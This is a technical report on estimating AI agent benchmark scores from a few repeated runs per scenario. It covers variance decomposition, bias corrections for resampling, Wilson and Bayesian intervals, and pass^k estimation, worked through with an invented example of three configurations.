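# Estimating agent benchmark scores from a few repeated runs, and deciding which close contenders get extra runs

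## What a score from a few repeated runs estimates

An agent benchmark is a collection of tasks for AI agents, which here means language models that work in steps. An agent calls a tool, reads the result and chooses its next action, until it finishes or runs out of time. A task might be to fix a bug in a code repository or find a free slot in several people's calendars. A task together with its starting state and scoring rule is called a *scenario*. Most scoring rules return a pass or a fail, and the benchmark's headline score is the share of passes.

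A benchmark ranks *configurations*. A configuration is a model together with its scaffold (the software that prompts the model, executes its tool calls and feeds back the output), prompt and settings. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that people commonly evaluate coding agents as models but deploy them as systems. The research group Epoch AI reports results on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, for each pairing of model and agent software, because the software affects the score.

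A *run* is one attempt by one configuration at one scenario, and a *sweep* is one run of every scenario. An evaluator who runs each of N scenarios R times gets R sweeps and a table of N × R passes and fails.

Runs of the same configuration on the same scenario often disagree, partly by design. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the serving software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, but the output still varies. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from Thinking Machines, traces this mainly to server load. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends on how many requests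 the server processes together, which varies with other customers' use. In an agent run, one changed token early on can change every later step. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, reports standard deviations above 1.5 percentage points between single-run scores on a software-repair benchmark, even at temperature zero.

Some of the variation between runs comes from outside the model. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists ambiguous task descriptions, plugin errors, slow or rate-limited external services, retry and timeout rules, and scoring functions that rely on fuzzy matching. For example, an agent fails a task with a ten-minute limit if a busy machine stretches its run to eleven minutes. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench recalibrated its tasks' time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0, and report fewer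 timeouts and errors, and so less measurement noise, than in version 3.0.

The obvious remedy is to run each scenario several times and average the scores, but runs cost money. Mustahsan and colleagues ran most of their agents 64 times per question but ran a slower "deep research" agent only 8 times, and they cut one benchmark from 824 questions to 50, citing the computation required in both cases. Three runs per scenario is a common choice. Agents Research Environments, Meta's software for running agent benchmarks, runs each scenario three times by default, and its command for preparing a submission to the Gaia2 benchmark's leaderboard also sets the number to three. Two of the phases in that command, one with cooperating agents and one with added disturbances, each use a subset of 160 scenarios, so together they take 960 runs per configuration. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), on engineering design,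 and *ORAgentBench* (2026), on operations research, also make three runs per task when they examine run-to-run variation. Most papers still run each task only once, according to Bjarnason and colleagues.

### Three targets for one average

Suppose a configuration passes 38 of its 60 runs. Its 63.3% average describes only those runs, but it can also be used to estimate three different quantities.

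The *one-sweep score* is the overall score that a single sweep would give. It varies randomly from sweep to sweep, which matters to a team that runs one sweep every night and has to decide how low the score may fall before anyone investigates.

The *fixed-benchmark score* is the average that the configuration would get on exactly these scenarios over infinitely many runs. A team needs this score when it has changed a prompt and wants to know whether the agent now does worse on its own test suite. An Anthropic engineering article on evaluations describes teams that cannot tell real regressions from noise. For a team with a settled test suite, the relevant noise is the variation between runs.

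The *new-scenario score* is the average score the configuration would get on the wider population from which the benchmark's scenarios supposedly come. A company choosing an agent for next year's support tickets needs this score, because none of those tickets appear in the benchmark.

NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 release from the US standards institute, distinguishes the last two as "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy". The choice can change a conclusion because, as NIST notes, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

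The new-scenario score rests on the assumption that the scenarios were drawn at random from a larger population. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes this as an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. Benchmarks rarely satisfy the assumption in full, because people pick scenarios for all sorts of reasons. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, took the 100 most recent public problems from a programming site, and they call it an idealisation to treat these as a sample from a population. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench removed saturated tasks from version 4.0, so the remaining tasks represent, at best, those that agents do not yet solve routinely. Neither the assumption nor more runs can correct a skewed selection, but the assumption is still useful for estimating how much the score depends on the particular scenarios in the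 set.

### An invented example

The following data are invented. Three configurations, A, B and C, each attempt the same 20 scenarios three times (N = 20, R = 3), and every run ends in a pass or a fail.

| Configuration | 3 passes | 2 passes | 1 pass | 0 passes | Total passes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 38 of 60 | 63.3% |
| B | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 36 of 60 | 60.0% |
| C | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 21 of 60 | 35.0% |

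So A passed all three runs on nine scenarios and none on four, and gave mixed results on the other seven. A and B are close, and comparing them will require knowing how they did on the same scenarios:

| | B: 3 passes | B: 2 passes | B: 1 pass | B: 0 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3 passes | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A: 2 passes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A: 1 pass | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A: 0 passes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

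The scenarios that are easy for A overlap with those that are easy for B more than chance would produce, but far from perfectly. For example, B passed one scenario every time, while A passed it only once.

### Standard error, confidence interval, coverage, bootstrap

If evaluators repeated the whole experiment many times and recorded the average score each time, the standard deviation of those averages would be the *standard error*. Evaluators usually have only one data set, so they estimate the standard error from it.

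A *confidence interval* is a range calculated from the data by a fixed method. The usual 95% method takes the average plus and minus 1.96 standard errors. A method's *coverage* is how often its intervals contain the true value when the experiment is repeated. A method labeled 95% that has only 70% coverage makes results look more certain than they are. Coverage can't be determined from a single interval, so researchers check it by simulation, where they set the true value themselves.

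The *bootstrap* simulates the repetition on a computer. The program draws at random from the observed results, putting each one back before the next draw, until it has an artificial data set as large as the original. It computes the score of that data set and repeats the process a few thousand times. The spread of the artificial scores estimates the spread that real repetitions would show. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many questions, where a formula is enough, but would keep it for complicated sampling schemes or estimators. A configuration's rank is one such estimator.

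All four definitions depend on what "repeating the experiment" means. It means new runs on the same 20 scenarios when estimating the fixed-benchmark score, and new runs on 20 new scenarios when estimating the new-scenario score. The same 63.3% has a different standard error in each case.

### The variance of an average score

A configuration's true success rate on scenario i, written pᵢ, is the share of runs it would pass if it were run endlessly. A single run scores 1 with probability pᵢ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). This variance is zero if the configuration always passes or always fails the scenario, and it peaks at 0.25 if the configuration passes half the time.

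The formulas need two summary quantities:

- *Within-scenario variance*, σ²: the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over scenarios. It measures variation between runs of the same configuration on the same scenario.
- *Between-scenario variance*, τ²: the variance of the true rates pᵢ from one scenario to another.

Start with the fixed benchmark. Averaging R independent runs of one scenario divides the variance by R, so the observed pass rate of scenario i has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/R. The overall score is the sum of N such pass rates, divided by N. Variances of independent quantities add up, and dividing a sum by N divides its variance by N². This gives

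Var(score, same scenarios) = (1/N²) × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/R = σ² / (NR).

Setting R = 1 gives the variance of a one-sweep score around the fixed-benchmark score, σ²/N.

For new scenarios the pᵢ are random as well, and the law of total variance splits the problem in two. The total variance equals the average variance with the scenarios fixed, plus the variance of the expected score as the scenarios change. The derivation above already supplies the fixed-scenario part, σ²/(NR). For the other part, the expected score on a given set of scenarios is the mean of its N true rates. These are N independent draws from a population with variance τ², so their mean has variance τ²/N. Adding the parts,

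Var(score, new scenarios) = (τ² + σ²/R) / N.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) derives this formula in two ways, and the second shows why R divides only one term. It sums the covariances over every pair of runs. Two runs of the same scenario share that scenario's success rate, so across the population their results have covariance τ². More runs of the same scenario don't average out this shared variation, and only adding scenarios reduces its effect on the score. The paper calls a single task an "instance", where this report says "scenario", and uses "scenario" for a group of tasks.

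Both formulas assume that runs of a given scenario are independent. Zhou and colleagues mention that this can fail if the provider caches answers or the service drifts during the evaluation. Meta's benchmark software also has an optional cache, which stores results to avoid re-running an identical scenario with an identical configuration. This is useful for debugging, but a cached result adds no information about run-to-run variation.

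Treating all NR runs as tosses of one coin, regardless of scenario, gives the wrong variance for both new scenarios and the fixed benchmark. With overall success rate μ, this "pooled" variance is μ(1 − μ)/(NR). For pass/fail results μ(1 − μ) equals τ² + σ², so the pooled variance is (τ² + σ²)/(NR). This is too small for new scenarios, where τ² should be divided by N, not NR, and too large for the fixed benchmark, where τ² should not appear at all.

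Pooling the runs can misstate the uncertainty considerably. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and found a standard error of 7.3 points for the new-scenario score, where pooling gave 2.5. On real programming results, Zhou and colleagues found that pooled intervals were about half as wide as they should be for new problems and about twice as wide as they should be for the fixed set. When they simulated data resembling three of their models, nominal 95% pooled intervals covered the population average in only 60% to 72% of the data sets, but covered the fixed-benchmark average almost always. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran a small coding agent four times on each of 128 tasks and estimated a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.01 points from the variation within tasks, compared with 1.75 from the pooled formula.

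Mustahsan and colleagues also print the pooled formula as their recommended standard error, even though their paper is about separating the two variances and they warn elsewhere against pooling individual trials. The intervals in their results tables are about as wide as the variance between question averages implies, so the error seems to be only in the printed formula.

### Estimating the two variances from three runs

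Nobody knows the true rates pᵢ. Write qᵢ for the observed pass rate of scenario i, which with three runs can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Plugging qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) into the definition of σ² gives too small an answer. Take a scenario that passes exactly half the time. Its true variance is 0.25, but in a quarter of cases three runs all come out the same way and the scenario looks perfectly steady. In the other three quarters qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) is 2/9. The average is 1/6, two thirds of the truth. The same factor, (R − 1)/R, holds for every success rate, so multiplying by its inverse removes the bias:

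estimated σ² = (1/N) × Σ [R/(R − 1)] × qᵢ(1 − qᵢ).

With R = 3, each mixed scenario contributes 1/3 and each unanimous one contributes 0. Only the average over scenarios is meaningful, because neither figure is a sensible estimate for a single scenario (1/3 exceeds the largest possible value, 0.25). With R = 1, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate, which is correct because a single run of each scenario contains no information about how much runs differ.

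The between-scenario variance needs a correction in the other direction. Observed pass rates scatter more than true ones, since luck spreads them out even when all scenarios are equally hard. Their sample variance s² = Σ(qᵢ − mean)²/(N − 1) has an expected value of τ² + σ²/R, and so

estimated τ² = s² − (estimated σ²)/R.

The estimate can be negative when scenarios hardly differ in difficulty, in which case it is usually set to zero. The new-scenario standard error is √(s²/N). It does not require estimating τ² and σ² separately, because s² already estimates τ² + σ²/R.

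For A, seven of the 20 scenarios are mixed, and the within-scenario variance is (7 × 1/3)/20 = 0.117. The sample variance of the 20 pass rates is 0.163. Subtracting 0.117/3 = 0.039 leaves a between-scenario variance of 0.124.

The *intraclass correlation* is the between-scenario variance as a share of the total, τ²/(τ² + σ²). For A it is 0.124/(0.124 + 0.117) = 0.51. It equals the correlation between two runs of the same scenario. At 1, every scenario either always passes or always fails, so repeated runs add no information. At 0, all scenarios are equally hard, and any differences between their results are due to luck. A's value is plausible for an agent, since Mustahsan and colleagues measured 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools. They interpret low values as poor reliability, but note that a benchmark whose scenarios are all about equally hard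 also produces a low value, no matter how consistent the agent is.

Leaving out the correction to τ² inflates the intraclass correlation when runs are few. The formula that Mustahsan and colleagues print for the between-task variance omits it, and on A's data would give a correlation of 0.58 instead of 0.51. Their reported correlations fall as runs accumulate, which they attribute to regression to the mean, but omitting the correction would produce much the same fall. For GPT-5 on the easiest GAIA level, they report a between-question variance of 0.185 and a correlation of 0.774 after 64 runs, which imply a within-question variance of 0.054. An uncorrected estimate from two runs would add half of that to the between-question variance, giving a correlation of 0.797, the figure they publish for two runs.

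Run-to-run noise can also be estimated by taking the standard deviation of the R sweep scores. Meta's software does this and reports that standard deviation divided by √R as the "±". The method estimates the right quantity for a fixed benchmark, but a standard deviation computed from only three scores is very imprecise. In a sample report from the documentation, the success rate for the category "Time", with ten scenarios and three runs each, is 20.0% ± 0.0%. The report also shows that three scenarios had at least one pass and only one had three passes, so two scenarios changed their result between runs. These changes cancelled out, leaving every sweep with two passes. The within-scenario formula gives (2 × 1/3)/10 = 0.067 for σ², and a standard error of √(0.067/30), or 4.7 points.

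Estimates based on variation within scenarios are steadier because every scenario contributes to them, but three runs are still few. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) also computes its "rerun standard error" from within-task variances, and cautions that three repetitions per task do not guarantee the nominal coverage. *ORAgentBench* reports its three-run standard deviations only as descriptive statistics and gives no confidence intervals.

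Applied to all three configurations of the example, the formulas give the following, with the last three rows in percentage points:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 63.3% | 60.0% | 35.0% |
| Within-scenario variance | 0.117 | 0.133 | 0.100 |
| Between-scenario variance | 0.124 | 0.115 | 0.136 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Standard deviation of a one-sweep score | 7.6 | 8.2 | 7.1 |
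| Standard error, fixed-benchmark score | 4.4 | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| Standard error, new-scenario score | 9.0 | 8.9 | 9.2 |

For A, the usual 95% range is 54.7% to 72.0% for the fixed-benchmark score and 45.7% to 81.0% for the new-scenario score. Pooling the 60 runs would give a standard error of 6.2 points, which is too large for the first score and too small for the second. If a team runs one more sweep of A, the result should vary around the observed 63.3% with a standard deviation of √(7.6² + 4.4²) = 8.8 points. This is wider than the 7.6 points in the table because that figure describes variation around the fixed-benchmark score, which the team knows only to within a standard error of 4.4 points.

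The 3.3-point gap between A and B is smaller than every standard error in the table, but each of those standard errors describes a single configuration, and A and B faced the same scenarios. Both passed every run on six of the 20 scenarios, and both failed every run on two. A *paired comparison* takes the difference between A and B on each scenario, which cancels the difficulty they share. Its standard error depends on joint counts like these as well as on the two rows of totals.

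## Resampling the runs within each scenario

A standard error describes the spread of a score with a single number. A team that runs one sweep every night may need the whole distribution, for instance to know how often an unchanged agent would score 50% or less. Resampling the recorded runs estimates that distribution. The simplest scheme leaves the scenarios as they are and works like this:

1. For each scenario, pick one of its R recorded runs at random.
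2. Average the N results. This average is one artificial sweep score.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 several thousand times and collect the scores.

The collected scores simulate the one-sweep score. To simulate the average of R sweeps, the program picks R runs per scenario with replacement and averages all N × R results. The one-sweep version estimates how much nightly scores vary, while the R-run version estimates how precisely the existing table determines the fixed-benchmark score.

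Resampling tries to estimate how much an agent's score varies between sweeps from perhaps three of them. Bjarnason and colleagues observed this variation by running ten sweeps of 500 software tasks for each agent they studied. One agent's scores ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%.

Most artificial sweeps mix runs from different real sweeps, which is valid if runs of different scenarios are independent. Resampling whole sweeps avoids this mixing, but with three sweeps the one-sweep distribution has at most three distinct values. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) compared the two schemes on 11 simulated models answering 30 questions up to 80 times each. Under both schemes, rankings from the resampled data agreed with the true ranking about as well as rankings from fresh data did. But the simulated answers were generated independently, so the comparison does not cover disturbances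 that affect a whole sweep.

### The exact distribution

With pass/fail results, simulation is unnecessary. An artificial run of scenario i passes with probability qᵢ, the observed pass rate, so the number of passes in an artificial sweep is a sum of N independent coin tosses with different biases. Let f(s) be the probability of s passes among the scenarios processed so far, starting from f(0) = 1. Adding scenario i changes it to

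new f(s) = (1 − qᵢ) × f(s) + qᵢ × f(s − 1).

This operation is called *convolution*. After N updates, f is the exact one-sweep distribution. For the R-run mean, the program applies the update R times per scenario.

In the invented example, configuration A passed nine scenarios every time and failed four every time. Only the other seven can vary: four with a pass rate of 2/3 and three with a pass rate of 1/3. The convolution gives

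| Passes in one artificial sweep of A | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 45% | 50% | 55% | 60% | 65% | 70% | 75% | 80% |
| Probability | 0.4% | 3.5% | 13.4% | 27.1% | 30.4% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 0.7% |

According to this table, A would score 50% or less on about one night in 26. A simulation converges on these probabilities as the number of draws grows, so going from 1,000 draws to 100,000 reduces only the simulation error and adds no information about the agent. Any remaining error in the table comes from having only 60 recorded runs.

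### Why the resampled spread is too narrow

The table's standard deviation is 6.2 points, while the formula for within-scenario variance gave 7.6. The formula includes the correction for small R, and plain resampling does not: an artificial run has the uncorrected variance qᵢ(1 − qᵢ). A short proof shows where the factor (R − 1)/R comes from. The observed rate qᵢ has mean pᵢ and variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/R, so the average of qᵢ² is pᵢ² + pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/R. It follows that

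E[qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)] = pᵢ − pᵢ² − pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/R = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) × (R − 1)/R.

The same factor applies to the variance of the overall score. With three runs, the resampled standard deviation is therefore √(2/3) = 0.816 times what it should be, or 18% too small. It is 11% too small with five runs and 5% too small with ten.

For A, the correction raises the spread of the one-sweep score from 6.2 to 7.6 points, and the spread of the three-run mean from 3.6 to 4.4 points.

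A nominal 95% interval that is 18% too narrow covers the true score only about 89% of the time, even if everything else about it is right. Zhou and colleagues measured the effect in simulations with 99 problems and five runs each. Resampling only the runs gave nominal 95% intervals that contained the fixed-benchmark score in 86% to 91% of data sets. Intervals using the corrected variance contained it in 91% to 95%. Both methods had the lowest coverage when nearly all the simulated problems either always passed or always failed, because the variance estimate then depends on the few problems with mixed results.

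To apply the correction in either version of the scheme, the program can multiply each artificial score's distance from the observed average by √(R/(R − 1)), which is 1.22 for three runs. Alternatively, for the R-run mean, it can draw R − 1 runs per scenario instead of R. The resampled variance is then qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)/(R − 1), which averages exactly pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/R.

With the corrected standard deviation of 7.6 points, a normal curve puts A at 50% or less on about 8% of nights, twice the raw figure. The 63.3% is itself uncertain, and allowing for that raises the standard deviation to 8.8 points and the share of nights to about 11%. If the team that watches nightly scores set an alarm from the raw table, it would go off far more often than they expect.

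### Scenarios where every run agrees

If all three runs of a scenario are passes, every resample of them contains only passes. The scenario then contributes no variance, as if the agent could never fail it. But a configuration with a true success rate of 0.8 has a 0.8³ = 0.512 probability of passing all three runs.

Milletarì and Kundu point out that when a task's runs all pass or all fail, the estimated standard error of its success rate is zero, although the true rate need not be 0 or 1. Such unanimous results are common. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the average model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of problems.

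This is a serious problem for statements about a single scenario, such as "the agent always solves this one", but it does not bias the corrected variance of the overall score. Take ten scenarios that each have a true rate of 0.8. On average, 5.2 of them are unanimous and contribute nothing, and the other 4.8 are mixed and contribute 1/3 each. The total is 1.6, which equals the true value, 10 × 0.8 × 0.2. Each mixed scenario contributes more than its true variance of 0.16, which offsets the zeros from the unanimous ones.

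An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one data set. A has seven mixed scenarios, but another three sweeps could plausibly produce five or nine, which would make the corrected one-sweep standard deviation 6.5 or 8.7 points. If no scenario gave mixed results, the estimate would be zero, even after multiplying by R/(R − 1). An evaluator in that position, or one who wants to describe individual scenarios, needs a method that does not treat the observed rates as the true rates.

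### Wilson intervals

The Wilson interval is a replacement for the usual "average plus and minus 1.96 standard errors" when the data are passes and fails. It contains every success rate that the observed rate does not contradict, using the standard error that the success rate in question would imply. With z = 1.96, its centre and half-width are

centre = (q + z²/2R) / (1 + z²/R),

half-width = [z / (1 + z²/R)] × √(q(1 − q)/R + z²/4R²).

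For three passes out of three, this gives a range of 44% to 100%, and for two out of three, 21% to 94%. The ranges are wide because three runs provide little information about a single scenario.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested such intervals in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The usual interval relies on the CLT, or central limit theorem, which states that averages of many independent results approximately follow a normal curve. For the test, they drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate they simulated 200 benchmarks with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, with one answer per question. Both the usual interval and the bootstrap fell short of their nominal coverage, even though the bootstrap used 10,000 draws. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals stayed close to nominal coverage at every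 size, as did Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior, which the next part explains.

Their smallest benchmarks, with three questions, are mathematically the same as one scenario with three runs. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues studied that case in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), using success rates modelled on agents that operate phone apps. With three runs per task, the usual interval contained the true rate only 25% of the time, because it shrinks to zero width when all three runs have the same result. The Wilson interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time.

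That 95% is an average over many success rates. If the true rate is 94%, the interval for two passes out of three ends just below it, so only three passes out of three produce an interval that contains the true rate. This happens 83% of the time.

Wilson intervals for single scenarios also do not combine into an interval for the overall score. Averaging their lower and upper ends across A's 20 scenarios gives 25% to 87%, while the fixed-benchmark interval is 55% to 72%. The averaged interval is too wide because it treats every scenario's error as running in the same direction, whereas independent errors mostly cancel. Applying the Wilson formula to all 60 runs at once would repeat the pooling error.

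### A prior for each scenario

Bayesian methods do give results that combine. They start from a *prior*, a distribution that describes what is believed about a success rate before any runs, and update it with the results to get a *posterior*. For pass/fail data the convenient prior is the Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), in which a and b work like imaginary earlier passes and failures. After s passes in R runs, the posterior is Beta(a + s, b + R − s), with mean

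(a + s) / (a + b + R).

The program draws a success rate for each scenario from that scenario's posterior, then averages the N rates. Repeating this gives a distribution for the fixed-benchmark score. To predict another sweep, the program also simulates a success or failure for each scenario, using the rate it just drawn as the probability of success. Scenarios where every run had the same result now vary too, because their posteriors are not concentrated entirely at 0 or 1.

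The choice of prior affects the average as well as the spread. With the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), three passes out of three give an expected pass rate of 4/5, and no passes give 1/5. The overall score becomes 0.6 times the observed average plus 20 points. A drops from 63.3% to 58.0%, and C, which failed all its runs on half the scenarios, rises from 35.0% to 41.0%. The gap shrinks from 28.3 points to 17.0.

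Using a separate uniform prior for each of 20 scenarios implies a strong prior on the overall score, even though each one looks neutral on its own. The average of 20 independent uniform rates has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of only 6.5 points. For 500 scenarios, the standard deviation would be 1.3 points. This prior distorts the estimate most when the agent really is consistent, so that all runs of a scenario give the same result. If the agent always passes 15 of the 20 scenarios and always fails the other five, then after three runs of each, the posterior for the overall score has a mean of 65% and a standard deviation of 3.7 points. The true score, 75%, lies well outside the 95% interval.

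The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), pulls estimates less strongly toward 50%. It turns three passes out of three into 87.5% and puts A at 60.0%. D'Oro and colleagues use it to convert unanimous results into plausible success rates for their simulations.

Hariri and colleagues recommend the uniform prior as a default. Their posterior's mean and standard deviation have closed forms, so computing them requires no simulation. Their software, Scorio, uses a normal approximation to turn these values into an interval. The interval is for the fixed-benchmark score, since the questions stay the same. They also prove that the posterior mean ranks models in the same order as the plain average. This follows from the formula above, because with equal numbers of runs, every score goes through the same linear transformation.

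Their experiments compare this method with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Using up to 80 attempts per question on competition mathematics, they counted how many were needed before the ranking settled into its final order. Their method took 44 attempts on average on one competition and 27 on another, while the best version of pass@k took about 70 and about 49. The plain average would have done as well as their method, because it gives the same ranking. The final order was also the order by average score after all 80 attempts, which favours methods that rank by averages. The results are a good reason to rank by averages rather than by pass@k, but they do not show that the prior improves a ranking.

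In a simulation from the same paper, it took many runs to reliably separate two close models. Their true averages were 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 questions. The better model came out ahead 84% of the time with 80 runs per question, and about 95% of the time with 199.

Evaluators can also build a prior from earlier runs of a related model, such as the previous version of the same agent. In simulations by Hariri and colleagues, a few old runs per question improved the ranking of the new versions when new runs were scarce. With 16 old runs, the prior improved the ranking at first but made it worse as new runs accumulated, because the old results kept pulling the scores towards the previous ranking.

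Bowyer and colleagues report good coverage for Bayesian intervals, but their main experiments drew the simulated success rates from the same distribution that the analysis used as its prior. This guarantees that Bayesian intervals have the right average coverage. Their tests with two different distributions are more informative, but the reported result is weaker: coverage generally did not fall below that of the usual interval. These tests also involve one success rate at a time, so they don't show what happens when an evaluator averages many scenarios that each have their own uniform prior.

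### Letting the scenarios share a prior

A *hierarchical model* estimates the prior from the data. It assumes that the true rates of all the scenarios come from one Beta distribution with mean μ = a/(a + b) and concentration κ = a + b. A high concentration means that the scenarios have similar success rates. If a and b are both below 1, the distribution is U-shaped, with most rates near 0 or 1. Matching the observed mean and the between-scenario variance gives

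κ = μ(1 − μ)/τ² − 1.

For A this is 0.2322/0.1237 − 1 = 0.88, and the prior is Beta(0.56, 0.32). Scenarios with three, two, one and no passes now have expected success rates of 92%, 66%, 40% and 14%. The prior's mean equals the observed average, so the upward and downward adjustments cancel and the overall mean remains 63.3%.

U-shaped priors fit real results better than the uniform prior does. Zhou and colleagues fitted a Beta distribution to each of their 16 models, and both parameters were below 1 for every model, which makes the distribution U-shaped. For GPT-4.1 the parameters were 0.17 and 0.11. With that prior, three passes out of three imply an expected pass rate of 97%, compared with 80% under the uniform prior. Zhou and colleagues warn that such fits are sensitive to small errors in the estimated between-scenario variance.

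Several groups fit shared priors of this kind when runs are few. *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, by Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, pools information across coding tasks. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) instead pools across candidates to rate 100 "skills" for an agent. Each skill has only a handful of pass/fail results, and the raw counts are too noisy to rank them, so the paper fits one prior per task to all the candidates. It also tries several upper limits on the concentration. Without a limit, the estimated concentration becomes infinite when the observed rates vary no more than expected by chance, and every candidate then gets the same rating.

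Fitting a prior and then treating it as known is called *empirical Bayes*, and it understates the uncertainty. For A, the posterior standard deviation of the fixed-benchmark score is 3.8 points, less than the 4.4 from the corrected variance. It is smaller because the calculation treats the fitted mean of 63.3% as known, although that mean is estimated from the same 60 runs. The fitted mean has a standard error of 9.0 points and a weight of κ/(κ + R), here 0.23, in the posterior mean of the overall score, so it adds 0.23 × 9.0 = 2.0 points of uncertainty. Combining the two as √(3.8² + 2.0²) gives 4.3 points, close to the 4.4 from the corrected variance.

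A fully Bayesian model includes this uncertainty by giving a and b their own priors. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) presents such a model as an alternative to the bootstrap. The model's posterior has no closed form, so a program has to simulate it. Bowyer and colleagues draw many pairs of mean and concentration from the priors, weight each pair by how well it explains the data, and resample the pairs in proportion to the weights. They tested this method on simulated groups of related questions, such as several questions about one text, which have the same structure as several runs of one scenario. Of all the intervals they tried, only this one had the right coverage at every sample size. The interval is for the mean of the shared prior, which corresponds to the new-scenario score. For the fixed-benchmark score,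 the program would average the scenarios' own rates instead.

The table below shows each method's results for A. The last column is the standard deviation of a prediction for the next sweep, including uncertainty in the fixed-benchmark score.

| Method | Mean | Uncertainty of fixed-benchmark score | Uncertainty of next sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain resampling | 63.3% | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| Resampling with R/(R − 1) correction | 63.3% | 4.4 | 8.8 |
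| Uniform prior for each scenario | 58.0% | 4.0 | 9.7 |
| Jeffreys prior for each scenario | 60.0% | 3.9 | 8.8 |
| Shared prior, allowing for uncertainty in its mean | 63.3% | 4.3 | 8.6 |

For an average score with three runs per scenario, the corrected variance is enough and is the easiest to compute. The shared prior gives nearly the same answer and also gives sensible estimates for individual scenarios. Separate uniform priors are a poor choice with so few runs because they shift the score by more than its standard error.

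### Graded scores

When a scoring rule gives partial credit, the resampling scheme and its bias stay the same. The variance of a scenario's R recorded scores, computed with R in the denominator, is on average (R − 1)/R of the true variance. Dividing by R − 1 instead corrects the bias. Exact convolution still works if the scores are multiples of a fixed step, such as 0.25, but the Wilson formula applies only to pass/fail scores.

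Hariri and colleagues extend their method to graded scores with the Dirichlet distribution, which generalizes the Beta to more than two outcomes. By default, they add one imaginary run for each possible grade. With five grades from 0 to 1, an agent with full marks on all three real runs of a scenario also gets five imaginary runs, so its expected score is (2.5 + 3)/8 = 69%. Finer grading adds more imaginary runs, which gives the default prior more weight relative to a small number of real runs.

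### Requiring every run to succeed

Some benchmarks report pass^k, the probability that k attempts at the same scenario all succeed. It can be much lower than the ordinary score. One agent studied by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, but its pass^5 was 15.5%. If c of a scenario's R runs passed, the unbiased estimate is the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only passes:

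C(c, k) / C(R, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With k = R = 3, only scenarios with three passes count. A has nine of them, so its pass^3 is 45%.

Drawing runs with replacement overestimates pass^k, because the program can pick the same successful run three times. For a scenario with two passes out of three, it gets three passes with probability (2/3)³ = 30%, although the real runs included a failure. Resampling A this way gives an average pass^3 of 51.5%. Milletarì and Kundu prove that the bias is always upward when k is greater than 1 and the true rate lies strictly between 0 and 1. For a scenario that passes half the time, the estimate from three runs with replacement averages 25%, twice the true pass^3 of 12.5%.

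Drawing without replacement removes the bias, but when k = R every draw contains all the runs. With three runs, every artificial score is therefore 45% and the spread is zero. Milletarì and Kundu's exact variance reduces in this case to pᵏ − p²ᵏ. R runs of one scenario give unbiased estimates only for powers of p up to pᴿ, so an unbiased estimate of this variance, which includes p²ᵏ, needs 2k runs. That is two runs per scenario for an ordinary score, where k = 1, and six for pass^3.

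With fewer runs, an evaluator has to rely on a model. Under a shared Beta prior, the expected pass^k is

[a/(a + b)] × [(a + 1)/(a + b + 1)] × … × [(a + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1)].

For A this gives 46.6% for pass^3, close to the observed 45%, and 39.9% for pass^5, which cannot be measured directly from three runs. Zhou and colleagues tested such predictions by fitting the Beta to three of their five runs and predicting the share of the same problems passed all five times. The average error was 1.5 points. When they fitted it to half the problems and predicted the share for the other half, the average error was 7.9 points, slightly worse than the 7.7 points from assuming that both halves had the same share.

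### Runs that are not independent

Everything so far assumes that runs are independent. Cached answers can violate this assumption, and they are hard to spot in the results. Zhou and colleagues note that caching would produce a within-scenario variance near zero and an intraclass correlation near 1. A truly consistent agent produces the same numbers, so you can tell the two apart only by checking the logs.

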